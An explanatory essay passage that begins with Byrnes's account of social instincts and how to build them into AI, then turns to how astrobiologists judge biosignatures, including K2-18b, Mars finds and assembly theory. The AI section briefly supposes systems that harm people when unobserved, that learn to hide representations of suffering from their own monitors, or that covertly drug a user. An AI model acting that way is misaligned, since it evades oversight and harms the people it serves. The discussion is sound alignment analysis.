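Brain scans offer some support for the second kind of failure. Harris and Fiske (2006) showed students photographs of people from different social groups. Photographs of homeless people and drug addicts produced less activity in a region at the front of the brain that is usually active when people think about others. But this region is in the cortex, and Byrnes places the flag in the steering subsystem, so the scans don't show that the flag was off.

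Sympathy itself can cause these failures. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and a person can end the unpleasantness by helping, by looking away, or by deciding that the friend is exaggerating. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking, and suggests they do so partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate and partly because anxiety holds their attention.

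### Building it into an AI

An AI that learns the way a brain does wouldn't acquire these instincts by itself. In *Two subsystems* (2022), Byrnes argues that it would have radically non-human motives by default, because its designers can give it any drives they like. To copy the human design, they would have to connect fixed detectors for faces, voices and movement directly to its cameras and microphones. They would also need to add predictors that take input from its world model, and a rule for when those predictors learn.

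An AI whose reward depends only on visible behaviour can learn that harming people is fine as long as it doesn't get caught. Byrnes imagines being offered a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for secretly vaporizing a planet of happy aliens, too far away ever to affect anyone on Earth. Most people would refuse, and Byrnes thinks this is because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI with a similar reward would have a reason to avoid even harm that no one could detect, so it might behave well when nobody is watching.

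In Byrnes's shortest description, the predictor learns only when the detectors fire. Taken literally, this rule would make "person" the correct answer every time, so a predictor that gave that answer for everything would never be wrong. The predictor must also learn from things that are not people, as it can in the 2024 version, where learning depends on attention to the senses.

Suppose a care robot is looking at a woman asleep under a blanket on a sofa. The robot's world model represents her because the robot saw her lie down. Its detectors find no face, voice or movement, so the predictor learns that this pattern is not a person. The designers could pause learning whenever the predictor is confident and the detectors find nothing. That would prevent this error, but it would also stop the predictor from correcting itself if it had become confident that a mannequin was a person.

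A commenter on Byrnes's imprinting sketch pointed out that a predictor that stops learning can also go out of date, like a probe after its model is retrained. This would matter more for an AI that is learning fast. Byrnes considered a rule that treats any judgement above 95% confidence as certain and learns from it. The rule might keep the predictor responding to the right thing, or slowly train it to respond to noise.

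The way humans read feelings would be even harder to copy in a robot. People can use their own feelings to understand someone else's because their bodies and feelings are similar. A robot might have a signal for a low battery, but it has nothing like grief or a stomach ache to learn from. Its designers would have to give it human-like internal states or train it on people's reports and expressions of feeling, which people can fake.

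Like a probe, the predictors could become unreliable if designers use them in training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's warning that such training also rewards thoughts that are harder to detect. An AI that finds human suffering unpleasant could learn to represent it in a form that its predictors miss. A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* doubted that people unlearn concepts this way, because knowledge that reveals someone's pain is usually useful for other things too. That may protect the concept, but an AI could keep it and still avoid seeing suffering by pointing its cameras elsewhere.

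Even accurate recognition and real sympathy would not be enough. Byrnes notes that sympathy alone gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, and thinks the wish for others' approval usually stops them. A robot that only wanted Ann to feel better would have the same motive, and making her tea would give it the opportunity.

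## How astrobiologists weigh a possible sign of life

A mistaken report of life on another planet can occupy scientists for decades, whereas an animal that mistakes a rustle in the grass for a predator loses only a few seconds. Over the last century or so, researchers have reported canals and vegetation on Mars and possible fossils in a Martian meteorite, and none of these claims won general acceptance. Astrobiologists have therefore worked out explicit ways to judge a biosignature, which is an observation that may be evidence of life.

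### Counting planets with and without life

Bayes' rule works for planets just as it does for figures in a clothes shop. After astronomers see a signal, the probability of life is

*P*(life | signal) = *P*(life) × *P*(signal | life) / [*P*(life) × *P*(signal | life) + *P*(no life) × *P*(signal | no life)].

Suppose that 1% of planets of a certain kind have life, and that 80% of those have a certain gas in their atmospheres. The answer then depends on how often non-living causes produce the gas. For 1,000 planets:

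| How often lifeless planets have the gas | Inhabited planets with the gas | Lifeless planets with the gas | Probability of life, given the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 89% |

Making the gas more common on inhabited planets would help much less. If all ten inhabited planets had it instead of eight, the 7% would rise only to 9%.

Each of these numbers depends on planetary context, such as a planet's age and size, the type of star it orbits and its distance from that star. The same gas can therefore be good evidence of life on one planet and poor evidence on another.

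### Numbers that nobody has

The main difficulty is that nobody knows the prior. We know of one inhabited planet, but we would find ourselves on an inhabited planet however rare life was. In the second row of the table, the gas is 800 times as likely with life as without it. Finding the gas makes life 99% probable if 10% of such planets have life, but less than 0.1% probable if one in a million does. Some researchers avoid the prior by reporting only the likelihood ratio. People with different priors can then agree on how strong the evidence is, but they may still disagree about whether the planet has life.

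The probability of the signal without life is also hard to estimate. To calculate it, researchers need a list of every non-living process that could produce the signal, and they can't be sure that the list is complete. The probability of the signal with life depends on what alien organisms do, which researchers know even less about.

### Concentrating on false positives

In *Life on the Edge*, Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2025) propose focusing on the probability of a false positive. Physics and chemistry limit what a lifeless planet can do, so researchers can at least model it. Astronomers also know of more than 5,000 planets around other stars and can tolerate missing many inhabited ones, because one confirmed case would teach them a great deal about where to look next.

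This favours specific signs over sensitive ones. A radio signal that spelled out the first 100 binary digits of π would be almost conclusive, although most living things would never send one. Oxygen may accompany a lot of complex life, but lifeless planets can accumulate it too. Within the solar system, which has only a few places to look, Arthur and colleagues recommend guarding much more carefully against false negatives.

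They also distinguish the false positive rate, which is how often lifeless planets show the signal, from the probability that a planet is lifeless and shows it:

*P*(signal and no life | context) = *P*(no life | context) × *P*(signal | no life, context).

Both factors change with context, and not always in the same direction. For example, liquid water could be a sign of life in a star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet's surface could be the right temperature for liquid water. Suppose that every inhabited planet has water. If 25% of planets in the middle of the zone have life, and 90% of the lifeless ones also have water, then finding water makes life 27% probable, barely above the prior. If 10% of planets near the edge have life, and 5% of the lifeless ones have water, then finding water there makes life 69% probable. Arthur and colleagues call a sign of life in a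 place where life would be unlikely a "peribiosignature", and suggest that astronomers may be more likely to find convincing evidence at the edges of the zone than in the middle.

The argument depends on life helping to keep the water liquid. Arthur and colleagues expect this because of Gaia theory, the controversial idea that living things regulate their planet's environment to their own benefit. If life instead appears on a quarter of all planets that have water, a planet with water has a 25% chance of life whether it is at the edge of the zone or in the middle. The general advice to look where non-living causes are rare still holds, but liquid water may be a poor example of it.

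### Ladders, levels and questions

Because the probabilities are so uncertain, astrobiologists have also developed procedures that break a claim into stages. Marc Neveu and colleagues designed the Ladder of Life Detection (2018) for missions within the solar system. It ranks evidence by how strongly it points to life. The lower rungs include rock textures that resemble the work of microbes, and possible waste products of metabolism. The higher rungs are the building blocks of biological molecules, then complex molecules that perform a function, then metabolism, then growth and reproduction, and finally Darwinian evolution, which no mission is likely to last long enough to observe. At every rung, the instrument has to be sensitive enough, free of contamination and able to repeat the result. Scientists should conclude that something is alive only after non-biological explanations have failed.

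The Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale, which James Green and colleagues at NASA proposed in 2021, follows a single claim as the evidence for it grows:

| Level | What researchers must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a signal that life is known to produce |
| 2 | Rule out contamination |
| 3 | Show that life could produce the signal in that environment |
| 4 | Show that every known non-living source is implausible there |
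| 5 | Detect a second, independent sign of life |
| 6 | Rule out the alternatives that others proposed after the announcement |
| 7 | Observe some further behaviour that life there should show |

Level 5 requires an independent signal because a related one adds little. Suppose 10% of lifeless planets have oxygen. Sunlight turns some oxygen into ozone, so perhaps 9% have both. Finding ozone too would therefore barely reduce the false positives. An unrelated sign that also occurs on 10% of lifeless planets would reduce them to 1%.

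Arthur and colleagues apply the scale to phosphine, a gas that astronomers reported in the clouds of Venus. Follow-up observations seem to support the detection, some researchers have described how microbes might survive in the clouds, and others have checked many non-living sources and found none plausible. The claim therefore arguably reaches level 4. But life on Venus still seems unlikely because the planet is so hot and dry, so a claim can get more than halfway up the scale and still probably be wrong. Arthur and colleagues also think levels 3 and 7 add little, because an ingenious modeller can nearly always imagine an organism that would produce the signal.

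A third procedure came out of a workshop in July 2021 with about 125 participants. Meadows, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Community Report From the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop*, set out its five questions:

1. Is the signal authentic, or could it come from the instrument or the analysis?
2. Have researchers identified it correctly, or could something else produce a similar signal?
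3. Could non-living processes produce it?
4. Would life be likely to produce it in this environment?
5. Do independent lines of evidence support a biological or a non-biological explanation?

Researchers can address the questions in any order and return to them as new data arrive. But the participants wanted high certainty on questions 1 and 2 before other scientists put much effort into the rest. Even moderate doubts add up, since a claim with an 80% chance of passing each of the first three questions has only about a 50% chance of passing all three.

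Question 4 departs from the Ladder's rule because the participants wanted scientists to test the life hypothesis in its own right, not just fall back on it when every other explanation has failed. Bayes' rule supports this, since a signal that is very unlikely without life is no evidence for life if it is equally unlikely with life.

### A gas on K2-18b

K2-18b, a planet with about 8.6 times the mass of Earth, orbits a small red star every 33 days. When it crosses in front of the star, some starlight passes through its atmosphere. Each gas absorbs light at particular wavelengths, so the planet blocks slightly more starlight at those wavelengths. In 2023 researchers using the James Webb Space Telescope reported methane and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, along with a weak hint of dimethyl sulfide (DMS). On Earth, DMS comes overwhelmingly from living things, especially marine plankton.

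In *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*, Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues (2025) then reported stronger evidence from one crossing, or transit, recorded by the telescope's mid-infrared instrument, MIRI. They tested 20 gases and found notable evidence for only two, DMS and the related dimethyl disulfide (DMDS). They could not tell which was present, but estimated that at least one made up 10 parts per million or more of the atmosphere, compared with less than one part per billion on Earth. Both gases break down quickly, so the team argued that only life was likely to replenish them fast enough.

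They gave the strength of the evidence as "3 sigma", which readers can easily mistake for near-certainty about life. In their main analysis, the spectrum was about 45 times as probable under a model that included the two gases as under the same model without them. This ratio isn't the probability of life, or even of DMS, because a gas that neither model includes might fit the spectrum better.

Other researchers soon questioned whether the signal was real. Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025), in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, reproduced the original spectrum by grouping the rows of pixels on MIRI's detector in the same way. But before any grouping, the measurements from neighbouring rows differed by 663 parts per million on average, and the disputed features are only about 250 parts per million. So they tried wider groups of eight rows, starting from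 each of the eight possible rows. One version favoured DMS or DMDS, four favoured chloroethane, which on Earth is mainly an industrial chemical, and three favoured no gas in particular. If a gas on the planet had caused the features, it should have appeared wherever the grouping started.

*Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) adds that the features are implausibly large. To produce them, the atmosphere would need to be at about 422 kelvin, but even a bare, perfectly dark planet in that orbit should reach only about 380 kelvin at its hottest point. The estimate of 422 is uncertain by more than 130 degrees either way, which weakens this argument. The two sides also disagree about how much more data they need. Madhusudhan and colleagues expected one to three more MIRI transits to raise the evidence to 4 or 5 sigma. Their critics estimated that just showing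 at 3 sigma that the spectrum isn't flat would require about 25. That would take more than six years, since the telescope can usually observe only four transits a year.

The identification is in doubt too. *Challenges in the detection of gases in exoplanet atmospheres* (2025) argues that comparing only a few gases can't establish a detection, and finds that several other gases, such as propyne, fit better than DMS. In *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules in the Atmosphere of Exoplanet K2-18*, Pica-Ciamarra and Madhusudhan (2025) widened the search to 661 molecules. They acknowledged that a few other gases fit some of the data about as well as DMS, but noted that these have few known plausible sources. Using context this way is reasonable, but it makes the identification of the gas depend partly on assumptions about the planet.

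Stevenson and colleagues applied all five questions to the claim and concluded that it did not meet the standard. On question 3, they cited possible non-living routes to DMS, which researchers have also found on a comet. On question 4, they accepted that life could make DMS on such a planet, but only by releasing sulfur gases much faster than life on Earth does. On question 5, they found no agreement among the teams that had reanalysed the data. Four new transits in the near infrared didn't help the case for DMS, because adding the gas to the model improved the odds by a factor of only 1.3, according to the summary in *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (Tsai, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026).

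### K2-18b in 2026

Scientists still disagree about what kind of planet K2-18b is. Madhusudhan and colleagues favour a "hycean" world, with a water ocean under a hydrogen atmosphere. If K2-18b has no ocean, nothing like marine plankton can live there, and the prior probability of life falls sharply. Tsai and colleagues instead modelled the planet with a deep, hydrogen-rich atmosphere and could account for its composition without DMS. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) mentions doubts about whether such a planet could have collected enough water for an ocean when it formed. *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) defends the ocean hypothesis.

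In September 2026 Madhusudhan's group responded to the objection that MIRI itself had produced the signal. In *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026) searched the spectra of ten planets for more than 150 gases. If the instrument had produced the signal, similar features should appear on planets of every kind. Instead they found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two other temperate planets, but not on the other seven, which are too hot or too large to be habitable. They concluded that gases probably caused the features.

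This is a sensible control that makes a simple instrument error less likely. But the survey left out the eight spectra that Stevenson and colleagues produced, so it doesn't test whether the features remain when the pixels are grouped differently. It also doesn't identify the gas. Binet and colleagues compared five versions of the K2-18b spectrum, and three gases (DMS, diethyl sulfide and chloroethane) passed their threshold in all five.

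Their method can also favour the wrong gas. On the hot planet WASP-17 b, it favoured a model with sulfuryl chloride by at least 16 to 1, although nobody has ever found that chemical in nature. Binet and colleagues think silicate clouds are the more likely explanation. The weakest of the five results for DMS on K2-18b was lower, at 9 to 1.

The claim has therefore not securely passed level 2 of the CoLD scale, at least if "contamination" includes instrument errors. Observing more transits would help, but only one of the ten planets in the survey, TOI-270 d, has another MIRI transit observation planned.

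### A spotted rock on Mars

On Mars, scientists are much surer of what they have detected than of what caused it. In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover examined Cheyava Falls, a reddish rock about a metre long in a valley that a river carved billions of years ago. Its surface has pale, millimetre-sized "leopard spots" with dark rims. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the rock and others near it contain organic carbon, iron phosphate and iron sulfide. The last two are probably vivianite and greigite, minerals that microbes in mud on Earth often produce when they get energy by reacting organic matter with iron and sulfate.

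The evidence from the rock is good on the points that are in doubt for K2-18b. Several instruments examined the rock up close, and nobody seriously doubts that the spots are there. The identification of the minerals is fairly good, although the rover inferred them mostly from their chemical elements and did not measure their crystal structure. Life is also a reasonable explanation given the setting, since the rock formed from wet mud that contained a possible source of energy.

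Scientists don't yet know whether the same minerals could have formed without life. Known non-living reactions can make them, but some need more heat than the rock seems to have experienced. There is therefore a good case for placing Cheyava Falls at level 3 of the CoLD scale, but not at level 4. Textures and possible waste products are both on low rungs of the Ladder of Life Detection. NASA calls the find a "potential biosignature", meaning it might have a biological origin but needs more study.

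Perseverance drilled a sample from the rock. Laboratories on Earth could examine it in far more detail, for example by measuring its iron and sulfur isotopes, because microbes often use lighter atoms slightly faster than heavier ones. But the sample is still on Mars, and in January 2026 the US Congress passed a budget that did not support NASA's existing programme to bring samples back. Meanwhile, researchers can study how likely such spots are to form without life by testing whether the same minerals form in cool, sterile mud.

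## Ruling out non-living causes

Nearly all the oxygen in Earth's air comes from living things. Astronomers now know of several other ways a planet could build up a lot of oxygen, though they once knew of none. Anyone who finds oxygen on a distant planet therefore has to check for each of these, usually by making a second measurement that would reveal it.

### Oxygen without life

Starlight can split carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide and oxygen:

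2 CO₂ → 2 CO + O₂.

Carbon monoxide and oxygen recombine very slowly by themselves. Fragments of water molecules speed this up, so even Mars, which has little water vapour, has only traces of both gases. On a drier planet they could accumulate, particularly around some small red stars whose ultraviolet light favours splitting over recombining. The process makes two molecules of carbon monoxide for every molecule of oxygen, so a lot of carbon monoxide would suggest that the oxygen formed this way.

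A planet can also gain oxygen by losing an ocean. Starlight splits water vapour high in the atmosphere, and the hydrogen escapes into space because it is so light. Rodrigo Luger and Rory Barnes pointed out in 2015 that small red stars are much brighter when young, so their planets could lose whole oceans early on. If Earth lost its ocean this way and kept all the oxygen, the pressure from that oxygen would be about 240 times that of today's atmosphere. Oxygen molecules absorb extra infrared light when they collide, and ten times as much oxygen means 100 times as many collisions, so such an atmosphere would stand out. But molten rock might soak up most of the oxygen and leave an Earth-like amount, in which case the best remaining clue would be a lack of water.

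Two other routes are possible on planets that still have oceans. On Earth, water vapour freezes out before it rises high enough for sunlight to split much of it. Robin Wordsworth and Raymond Pierrehumbert showed in 2014 that this protection fails if the air contains too little nitrogen or other gas that doesn't freeze. In 2021, Joshua Krissansen-Totton and colleagues modelled planets with tens of times as much water as Earth. The weight of the water stops the rock below from melting, so volcanoes no longer supply the gases and fresh rock that normally use up oxygen.

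In the simplest version of each case, astronomers would expect to see:

| Source of the oxygen | Carbon monoxide | Oxygen collisions | Water vapour | Methane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide splitting on a dry planet | Strong | Weak | Little | Little |
| A lost ocean | Weak | Strong | Little | Little |
| Too little nitrogen | Weak | Weak | Present | Little |
| A very deep ocean | Weak | Weak | Present | Little |
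| Life like Earth's | Weak | Weak | Present | Present |

Methane is the only one of these four measurements that distinguishes life from the two non-living causes that leave an ocean in place. It lasts only about ten years in Earth's oxygen-rich air, so if a planet has plenty of both gases, something must be replacing the methane quickly. Astronomers could also check the nitrogen directly or look for changes in brightness as continents rotate into view.

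These tests can also reject a planet that has life. Earth's air contains only about two parts per million of methane, which would be hard to detect from far away. Carbon monoxide is a common sign that a planet is lifeless, but Arthur and colleagues note that living things can also cause it to build up. *Early Exploration of the Scientific Discovery Space for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2026) describes projects for a large space telescope that NASA is planning, including distinguishing real from false signs of life.

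### A meteorite from Mars

In 1984 a search party in Antarctica found ALH84001, a meteorite from Mars. In 1996 David McKay and colleagues reported four features inside it that might be traces of ancient microbes.

| Feature | Why it suggested life | How it could form without life |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded grains of carbonate | Microbes can cause similar grains to form | Carbonate forms similar shapes around organic matter from lifeless meteorites |
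| Tiny crystals of magnetite | Some bacteria make crystals like these | Heat can turn iron-rich carbonate into magnetite |
| Ring-shaped organic molecules | Decaying organisms leave them behind | They are common in meteorites, and reactions between water and rock can make organic matter |
| Worm-like shapes | They looked like fossil bacteria | Mineral surfaces can have similar textures, and many of the shapes are smaller than any known bacterium |

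McKay's team accepted that each feature could have formed without life, but argued that life was the best explanation for all four together. This is reasonable if the features are independent and each favours life a little. Four independent features, each twice as likely with life as without it, would give a combined likelihood ratio of 16. But if each is about as likely without life, the ratio stays near 1 however many there are. The features weren't clearly independent either, because in 2001 D. C. Golden and colleagues made both the carbonate and the magnetite with one simple non-living process.

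In *False Biosignatures on Mars*, McMahon and Cosmidis (2021) considered the origin of the meteorite's features still unclear, but no longer found the case for life compelling. In 2022 Andrew Steele and colleagues traced the meteorite's organic matter to reactions between water and rock on early Mars. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence of Life Detection*, write that this arguably ended the case for life. Few scientists now count the meteorite as evidence of life.

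### The Viking experiment

The evidence from NASA's two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, is harder to dismiss. In their labelled-release experiment, each lander moistened soil with nutrients containing radioactive carbon. Any microbes that ate the nutrients should have given off radioactive gas. At both sites, fresh soil quickly released gas, while soil that had first been heated to 160°C for three hours released almost none. Before the mission, scientists had agreed that this pattern would indicate life.

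Two other results suggested a chemical reaction instead. A second dose of nutrients should have made any living microbes release more gas, but about a fifth of the gas disappeared. Gilbert Levin, who led the experiment, suggested that the microbes had died by then. Another instrument heated the soil to look for organic molecules and found only simple chlorine compounds, which its team took for traces of cleaning fluid from Earth. Most scientists concluded that a reactive chemical in the soil had broken down the nutrients. The heated control sample couldn't rule this out, because heat can destroy a reactive chemical as well as a microbe.

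The argument from missing organic matter later weakened. In 2008 the Phoenix lander found perchlorate, a chlorine-rich salt, in Martian soil. Heating perchlorate with organic matter destroys much of the organic matter and can produce the same chlorine compounds that Viking found. The Curiosity rover has since confirmed that Mars has organic molecules. For these reasons, The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists warn we may be missing signs of alien life across the universe* describes Viking as a possible false negative.

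But perchlorate also supports the chemical explanation. Richard Quinn and colleagues (2013) exposed it to radiation like that on the Martian surface and found that one of the products could release gas from the nutrients much as Viking had recorded. Levin maintained that no chemical explanation accounted for all the results, according to *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology* (2026). Most scientists still favour a chemical explanation, but no later mission has repeated the experiment. Levin proposed a better control, giving the soil both left- and right-handed forms of the nutrients. Life on Earth strongly prefers one form of many molecules, while a simple reactive chemical should break down both equally.

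### Minerals that look like fossils

Geologists have been mistaking minerals for fossils since the nineteenth century, when some of them took layered structures in Canadian rock for the shells of an ancient sea creature. McMahon and Cosmidis review the processes that could produce such mimics on Mars. Chemical gardens are among the oldest known, and anyone can grow one in a dish:

1. A grain of metal salt begins to dissolve in an alkaline solution of silica.
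2. A thin skin of silica gel forms around the grain.
3. Water seeps in through the skin until the pressure bursts it.
4. A jet of fluid escapes and grows a new skin, which becomes a hollow tube.

The tubes can branch, coil and rejoin. Scientists had treated several of these features as strong evidence of life in very old rocks because they knew of no suitable non-living cause. McMahon then produced these features in the laboratory (*Earth's earliest and deepest purported fossils may be iron-mineralized chemical gardens*, 2019).

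Organic matter doesn't rule out a non-living cause either. When hydrogen sulfide reacts with oxygen in water that contains simple organic molecules, it can form microscopic spheres and tubes of sulfur with an organic coating. In silica-rich surroundings, the sulfur soon leaks away and leaves hollow organic shells, much like the fossil microbes in rocks about two billion years old. The structures form at temperatures from 4°C to room temperature, in fresh or salty water, so early Mars may well have had suitable conditions.

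Non-living processes can also produce larger structures that look biological. Stromatolites are layered mounds that microbes build up in shallow water. Paint sprayed onto a flat surface can form layered domes and columns of the same shape, though less than a centimetre across, and similar ones are found on the floors of car factories. Mineral-rich droplets around a hot spring might build up into the same shapes.

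Ageing can make false fossils even harder to recognize, because they could outlast real ones in strongly heated rock. For *Tricks of Nature From the Ancient Earth and Early Mars*, Hirsch, McMahon and colleagues (2026) grew iron-rich chemical gardens and heated them in sealed tubes of water for three days to imitate the effects of long burial. They compared the results with an earlier experiment on the iron-coated sheaths of a bacterium. Those sheaths became significantly shorter at 150°C and had disappeared by 280°C, while the chemical-garden filaments didn't become significantly shorter until 250°C and were still recognizable at 300°C.

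The comparison covers one kind of bacterium and one recipe, and Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe isn't a realistic copy of nature. Nobody has yet shown that iron-rich filaments in natural rocks are chemical gardens. Some differences could also help tell the two apart. For example, the bacterial sheaths are rough outside and smooth inside, while the chemical-garden tubes are smooth outside and rough inside, although heating may hide this.

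McMahon and Cosmidis point out that many mimics form where there is liquid water, organic matter and a source of chemical energy, which are also the conditions that life needs. Finding that a site was once habitable therefore makes life more plausible, but it can also make lifelike minerals more likely.

### Causes nobody has thought of

Julie Cosmidis explains in *A Conversation with Julie Cosmidis* that chemists often found these mimics by chance while studying self-organization for unrelated reasons, so astrobiologists don't always know about them. Vickers and colleagues argue that this makes it risky to infer "it is probably alive" from "we know of no non-living cause". Philosophers call this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

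Several reported signs of life later turned out to have possible non-living causes. In the 1950s William Sinton found dark bands in the spectrum of light from Mars and argued that plants were extremely likely to live there. The bands came from heavy hydrogen in Earth's atmosphere. In 2016 Allen Nutman and colleagues reported stromatolites in Greenland rocks 3.7 billion years old, after ruling out the non-living causes they knew of. Two years later Abigail Allwood and colleagues proposed that geological forces had squeezed ordinary layers into that shape, though Nutman's team still defends its interpretation. Researchers have also proposed several non-living sources for phosphine, a gas reported on Venus.

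An unknown cause can greatly reduce the probability that a gas comes from life. In the earlier example of 1,000 planets, finding the gas made life 89% probable when only 0.1% of lifeless planets had it. If an unknown process also produces the gas on 1% of lifeless planets, the probability falls to 42%, and further work on the known processes can barely raise it.

Nobody can assign a probability to the unknown process. Defaulting to 50% doesn't help, because there is no reason to think the true value is near 50%. Vickers and colleagues therefore distinguish two tasks that are easy to confuse: ruling out the known causes, and judging how thoroughly anyone has looked for others. Failing to find another cause is strong evidence against one after decades of searching by many teams, but almost no evidence at the start of a search. A claim could reach level 4 of the CoLD scale in either situation,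 because that level only requires researchers to rule out the known causes.

They recommend the method that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses to express confidence. A committee would judge how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree, then combine the two into a grade from low to very high confidence. Just after an announcement, the committee would often say that it is too early to tell. For the Greenland rocks, the grade would have gone from undefined in 2016 to low by 2019.

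This would restrain a single overconfident team, but it would help less if the experts agree only because none of them has thought of the right alternative. Vickers and colleagues recognize this worry and suggest involving historians and philosophers who know how earlier claims failed. Their call for more research on non-living mimics seems more useful, because that research could shorten the list of unknown causes.

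### Testing without a complete list

In *Ascertaining the Uncertainty in Astrobiology*, Gillen accepts that the list of non-living causes will never be complete and defines a biosignature accordingly. Life must be a known possible explanation, and researchers must have "reasonably explored and ruled out" the possible non-living causes. Scientists can then keep using the word without claiming certainty, although they still have to agree on what counts as reasonable.

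*An Alternative Approach for Assessing Biogenicity* objects to treating a non-living origin as the default. Scientists examine a possible fossil because it already looks promising, so it is more likely to be real than an object picked at random. That is true, but if a lifelike shape has already raised the starting probability, the same shape can't count again as evidence.

In *False positives and the challenge of testing the alien hypothesis*, Foote, Sinhadc and colleagues (2022) show that a confident claim to have found life somewhere needs either a strong prior reason to expect life there or a sign that non-living processes cannot produce. They argue that scientists need a general theory of what makes something alive to find such a sign, and that they could test this theory in experiments on the origin of life. The search would then no longer depend on listing every non-living process.

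But the claim that "nothing else can do this" covers unknown causes too, so the theory would need very strong support. It would also have to define where life begins in the chemistry that leads to it. McMahon and Cosmidis point out that in current models of life's origin, proteins, RNA and even DNA may have appeared before the first living things. Still, the advantage of a theory over a list is that researchers can try to refute it with any non-living system they can build.

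Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, looks for a way to manage without either a theory or a list. Let *f* be the fraction of planets where life produces the signal, and *C* the probability that something else produces it on any given planet. With a perfect detector, the probability of seeing the signal on a planet is

*P*(signal) = 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *C*).

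If 60% of planets show the signal, life could be causing all of these signals (*f* = 0.6, *C* = 0) or none (*f* = 0, *C* = 0.6). Kipping calculates that astronomers who assume almost nothing about either number would need to survey at least about 10,000 planets to have any chance of strong evidence for life. The Habitable Worlds Observatory is likely to survey about 25. Not knowing *C* is a bigger problem than *C* being large. If astronomers knew *C* exactly, 25 planets could provide strong evidence in the best case, even if *C* were 0.87.

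Kipping's solution is to compare two groups of planets, A and B, where life should be more common in A but *C* is the same in both. Dividing the fraction of planets without the signal in A by the fraction in B gives

(1 − *f*_A)(1 − *C*) / [(1 − *f*_B)(1 − *C*)] = (1 − *f*_A) / (1 − *f*_B),

so *C* cancels out. Suppose a very large survey finds the signal on 80% of the planets in A and 40% in B. The ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so life must produce the signal on at least two-thirds of the planets in A, whatever the other causes are. In a survey of only 24 planets, Kipping finds that 24% of the possible results would give strong evidence for life. With 76 or more planets, at least half would.

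This method allows for causes nobody has imagined, but it depends on finding two suitable groups. Whatever makes life more common in group A, such as temperature or water, will often change the non-living chemistry too. For example, comparing planets of red stars with planets of Sun-like stars would be a poor test for oxygen, because red stars are more likely to strip away their planets' oceans.

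### Missing life that is there

Every test added to prevent false positives can also reject real life. Inge Loes ten Kate and colleagues argued in *Nature Astronomy* in 2026 that astrobiologists have paid too little attention to this risk. According to Utrecht University's *Missed opportunities in the search for extraterrestrial life*, traces of life may not survive, may be too faint to detect, or may be of a kind the instruments cannot measure. Chemical reactions can also remove a gas from the air as fast as organisms produce it.

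Searches can also miss life by looking in the wrong place. Freie Universität Berlin's *Have We Been Missing Signs of Extraterrestrial Life* (2026) gives the example of icy moons such as Saturn's Enceladus, where simple organisms might live in an ocean beneath thick ice. Life may also be dormant when a spacecraft arrives, or too sparse to change its surroundings much. Life on Earth would have been easy to miss too. Arthur and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth's atmosphere has shown recognizable signs of life for only about two billion years, just over half the time life has existed here.

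Ten Kate's team warns that space agencies might stop exploring a place that has life, or choose the wrong instruments for the next mission. The team also warns that governments might allow mining that destroys unnoticed organisms on another world. Ten Kate says the iron-bearing minerals that Perseverance found on Mars are not a false negative, but could become one if nobody investigates them further.

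The team wants mission planners to estimate how likely their instruments are to miss life, and to state in advance which hypothesis each measurement will test. It also recommends combining laboratory experiments, computer models and fieldwork, using AI to look for patterns people might overlook, and studying a landing site in detail before sending a spacecraft there.

McMahon and Cosmidis are less worried about the current generation of Mars rovers. They think geologists have studied so many traces of microbes on Earth that a rover with modern instruments would probably find similar traces if its samples contained them. Their reasoning applies best to life that resembles Earth's, and ten Kate's team is also concerned about other kinds of life.

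Scientists can measure part of this risk on Earth, where they already know the answer. In 2006, Rafael Navarro-González and colleagues tested Viking's method for finding organic matter on soils from some of the world's driest places, including Chile's Atacama Desert and Antarctica's dry valleys. They found that it could miss the small amounts of organic matter in those soils.

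## Signs of life that assume no particular chemistry

Viking's labelled-release experiment could only detect microbes that could live on the nutrients the landers supplied. Most other signs of life, from oxygen to fossil cells, also rely on what organisms do on Earth. All known organisms seem to share one ancestor, so biologists have a single example to generalize from. Life elsewhere might use very different molecules, since chemists estimate that more than 10^60 small, drug-like ones are possible. Astrobiologists therefore want agnostic biosignatures, signs of life that don't assume any particular biochemistry. One approach is to measure how hard a molecule is to build. Another is to train a computer program on living and non-living material so that it learns to distinguish them.

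### Counting the steps

Assembly theory, which the chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and others developed, takes the first approach. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps that can build it from basic parts, if anything already built can be reused for free. For the string BANANA, with letters as the parts:

1. N + A → NA
2. B + A → BA
3. BA + NA → BANA
4. BANA + NA → BANANA

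The second NA doesn't have to be built again because step 1 already made one. The only six-letter strings that three steps can make are a pair repeated three times or a triple repeated twice, so BANANA has an index of 4. NANANA has an index of 3, and PLANET, in which nothing repeats, has an index of 5.

In a molecule, the parts are the bonds between atoms other than hydrogen. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) gives an index of 7 for the amino acid asparagine, 12 for the amino acid tryptophan and 21 for ATP, which carries energy in cells.

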